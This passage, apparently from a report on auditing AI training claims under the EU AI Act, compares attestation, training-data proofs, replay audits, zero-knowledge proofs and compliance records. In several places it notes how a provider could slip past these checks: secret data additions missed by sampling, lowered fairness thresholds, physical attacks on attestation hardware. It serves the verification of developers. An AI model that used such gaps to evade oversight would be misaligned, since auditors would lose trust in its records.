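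*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to the steps of building a language model. Its reports link the hashes of a program's inputs to the hashes of its outputs. One report can show that a program turned raw data into a training set, and another that a training program turned this set into a model. A third kind shows that a program calculated how an attribute, such as word length, is distributed across a data set. A provider could use such a report to prove that it had run a statistical check for bias without revealing the data, but the report would not show that anyone had read the result.

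Attestation added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, but some checks on data added much more. Calculating an attribute's distribution in a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the program had to hash each record as it read it from disk. The calculation took hardly any extra time when the data fit in protected memory.

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as intended and exclude physical attacks, which is a serious gap if the provider under investigation owns the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that these environments are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access, and cites an attack that taps the connection between processor and memory. Renting the machines from an independent cloud company would reduce this risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests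 that attestation could one day show that a developer had not used a prohibited data set, but concludes that AI chips need more research before regulators can rely on them for such purposes.

### Proofs of what a model was trained on

#### The 2023 protocol

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to convince a verifier that a model came from a particular data set. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier then checks three things:

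1. **The order of the data.** The developer has to derive a random seed from the hashes of all the data items and a number r of its own choosing: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r). Here H is the hash function and ∘ joins the results together. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Replacing one item changes the whole order, which makes it much harder to forge a transcript by searching for substitute batches.
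2. **Memorization.** A model tends to predict a text best just after training on it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates M(d, W) = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on d. This should jump at the first checkpoint after the point where the developer claims to have used d.
3. **Selected segments.** The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the developer's, allowing for small differences between computers.

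Outsiders who attempt membership inference have no comparable model that was trained without the text. Here, the earlier checkpoint fills that role.

Choi and colleagues experimented mainly with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Checking the data order and testing 1% of the data for memorization added about 1.3% to the computation used for training. These checks could reveal that a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

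Secret additions are harder to detect, because verifiers can't test for texts they don't know about. Repeating a segment can expose additions, but only in that segment. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If one contained extra data and nothing in the transcript looked suspicious, a verifier who repeated two segments at random would have an 11% chance of picking the one with the extra data. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI occurred.

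#### Successors that replay random steps

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model's weights at every update, link the records in a signed chain, and repeat a random 1% of the updates. In their experiments this reliably detected added data, which the method from 2023 did not. They tested models with up to 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took at most 19% longer than usual.

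Replaying 1% of updates works best against widespread cheating. On its own, it has about a 10% chance of catching a developer who made ten improper updates and a 95% chance of catching one who made 299. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of extra data that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. Their fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

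Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. If five of 200 steps are faulty, checking ten at random gives a 23% chance of selecting at least one of them. The auditor can instead check more of the steps with unusual reported values. In two experiments with altered learning rates, this reduced the time needed for a 90% chance of selecting a faulty step by 49% and 67% compared with purely random checks. When the fault was skipped updates that did not stand out in the records, this method took 38% longer than random checks.

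Xia and colleagues do not try to detect harmful data that a company has openly declared, so a company that trains on a biased data set exactly as agreed will pass their protocol. It will also pass the other protocols, which can establish which data a provider used but not whether anyone examined the data for bias.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits in advance to a list of data sources and to rules on which items are eligible, then uses such proofs to show that every training step used only eligible items. If the rules excluded books whose publishers had opted out of data mining, this would be strong evidence that the developer had honored those opt-outs in training, provided the list identified the books correctly.

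The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four weeks.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving a finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the model scored on them. Although the paper calls this a "proof of training", it is a behavioral test with a cryptographic guarantee. The auditor can be sure that the score is genuine and that the developer didn't adapt the model to the questions after seeing them. But a developer that never examined its training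 data could supply an equally valid proof.

### Frameworks for collecting the evidence

The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues sets out what assessors should check in a high-risk system. It splits the AI Act's duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Each activity is a control or a test applied to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

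Of the 31 activities for data governance, risk management, quality management, technical documentation and record-keeping, 28 are controls. The mapping lists bias detection under fairness and classifies it as a test, but this test covers data and processes. It checks whether anyone has examined the data sets for gaps in representation.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system for detecting cyberattacks on vehicles, working with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some of the entries describe finished work, such as balancing the examples of attacks in the data. Others are instructions for work still to be done, such as providing a datasheet on where the data came from. An assessor would need to see evidence of the finished work and wait for the remaining work to be completed.

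Cilla Ugarte and colleagues want the training software to produce evidence while it runs. They extend OSCAL, NIST's format for security compliance, with 16 properties for AI. Some of these link each check to the risk it addresses, the planned remedy and the company's policy. Others record why a threshold is defensible and whom the company consulted about it. During training, seven software probes collect information such as hashes of the data, the versions of installed software and the functions the code called. A failed check automatically adds an entry to a list of problems to fix, and it can also stop the training.

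Evidence produced this way is harder to write up from memory months later. But the provider still controls the computer and sets the thresholds, so it could make the credit data pass by lowering the minimum for age from 0.50 to 0.25.

### An assurance argument for one claim

An assurance argument breaks a claim down into smaller claims, each of which the available evidence can support or refute. Suppose a provider claims that "training data were examined for bias and the problems found were addressed". This contains at least six sub-claims:

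| Sub-claim | Suitable evidence | What a bias benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| The provider examined the same data that it used for training | Matching hashes, attestation or replayed training steps | Nothing |
| It examined them before training, using suitable methods | The dated analysis, its code and an interview with the analyst | A large bias in the model casts doubt on the methods |
| It considered the relevant groups | Written reasons for the choice, and an inspector's own analysis of the data | Poor results for a group that nobody considered count against the provider |
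| It decided what to do about each problem | A list of findings, with decisions, names and dates | Nothing |
| It carried out those decisions | Differences between versions of the data and the training code | Weak support if the bias is small |
| The measures reduced the bias | Data and test results from before and after the measures | Direct evidence for the groups and situations it covers |

The credit-scoring example shows how a good score can hide a failure elsewhere in the argument. After the age check failed, the researchers reweighted the training examples by gender only. The trained model's gap between men and women was 0.012, well within the limit of 0.10, so a benchmark that tested only gender would have given an excellent result. The records show that the age problem was still open. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that another round of work would have to address it before the system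 went on sale. A provider that stopped there could not truthfully claim to have addressed the problems it found.

The whole claim is true only if all six sub-claims are. If an assessor considers each sub-claim 90% likely and treats them as independent, the whole claim is 53% likely. A benchmark that made the assessor certain of the last sub-claim would raise this to just 59%. But one reliable record showing that the provider ignored a problem would refute the whole claim.

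The benchmark is still worth running early because it takes few resources and may help the inspector decide which records to read first. If the records describe a correction for gender bias but the model treats men and women very differently, the inspector can ask whether the correction failed or the provider never applied it.

### Cost, confidentiality and access

Reading a sample of logs is practical for finding common faults but not rare ones. A reader needs 36 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 8% of them, which takes just over an hour at two minutes per episode. For a fault that occurs in 0.01% of episodes, the reader needs 30,000, which takes about 1,000 hours. Automated searches are the only realistic option for faults that rare.

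Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to replaying training. The 2023 protocol requires the developer to disclose its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement between countries and expects that repeating parts of a training run on those computers could verify practically all of its properties. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the model, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

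Outside auditors therefore need much more than permission to use the model:

- To sample logs, they need a complete list of episodes and the right to choose from it after the provider has sealed it.
- To replay training, they need the checkpoints, the data and suitable hardware.
- To judge decisions, they need internal documents and private conversations with staff.

The AI Office can demand much of this evidence when it inspects the AI systems it supervises. An auditor hired by the provider gets only what the contract allows, and should report anything the provider refused to show. Otherwise readers may mistake a clean result from a sample the provider chose for one from a random sample.

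### Which evidence suits which duty

In the table, "direct" evidence is a product of the required activity or a measurement of the required property. "Supporting" evidence makes compliance more likely but isn't enough alone. "Contradict only" means a bad finding counts against the provider, while a good one adds little. For the Article 55 duty to evaluate models, the test result is direct evidence only if it comes with a report of how the provider did the testing.

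| Duty in the AI Act | Behavioral test result | Inspection of the data | Staff interviews | Records and logs | Attestation or training proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a risk management system (Article 9) | Contradict only | Contradict only | Supporting | Direct | Supporting |
| Examine data for bias (Article 10(2)) | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting | Direct | Supporting |
| Use representative data (Article 10(3)) | Contradict only | Direct | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting |
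| Keep technical documentation (Articles 11 and 53) | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting | Direct | Supporting |
| Build a system that can log events (Article 12) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Supporting | Direct | Irrelevant |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | Direct | Supporting | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting |
| Run a quality management system (Article 17) | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting | Direct | Irrelevant |
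| Have a copyright policy (Article 53) | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting | Direct | Supporting |
| Publish a summary of training content (Article 53) | Contradict only | Supporting | Supporting | Direct | Supporting |
| Evaluate the model (Article 55) | Direct | Irrelevant | Supporting | Direct | Supporting |
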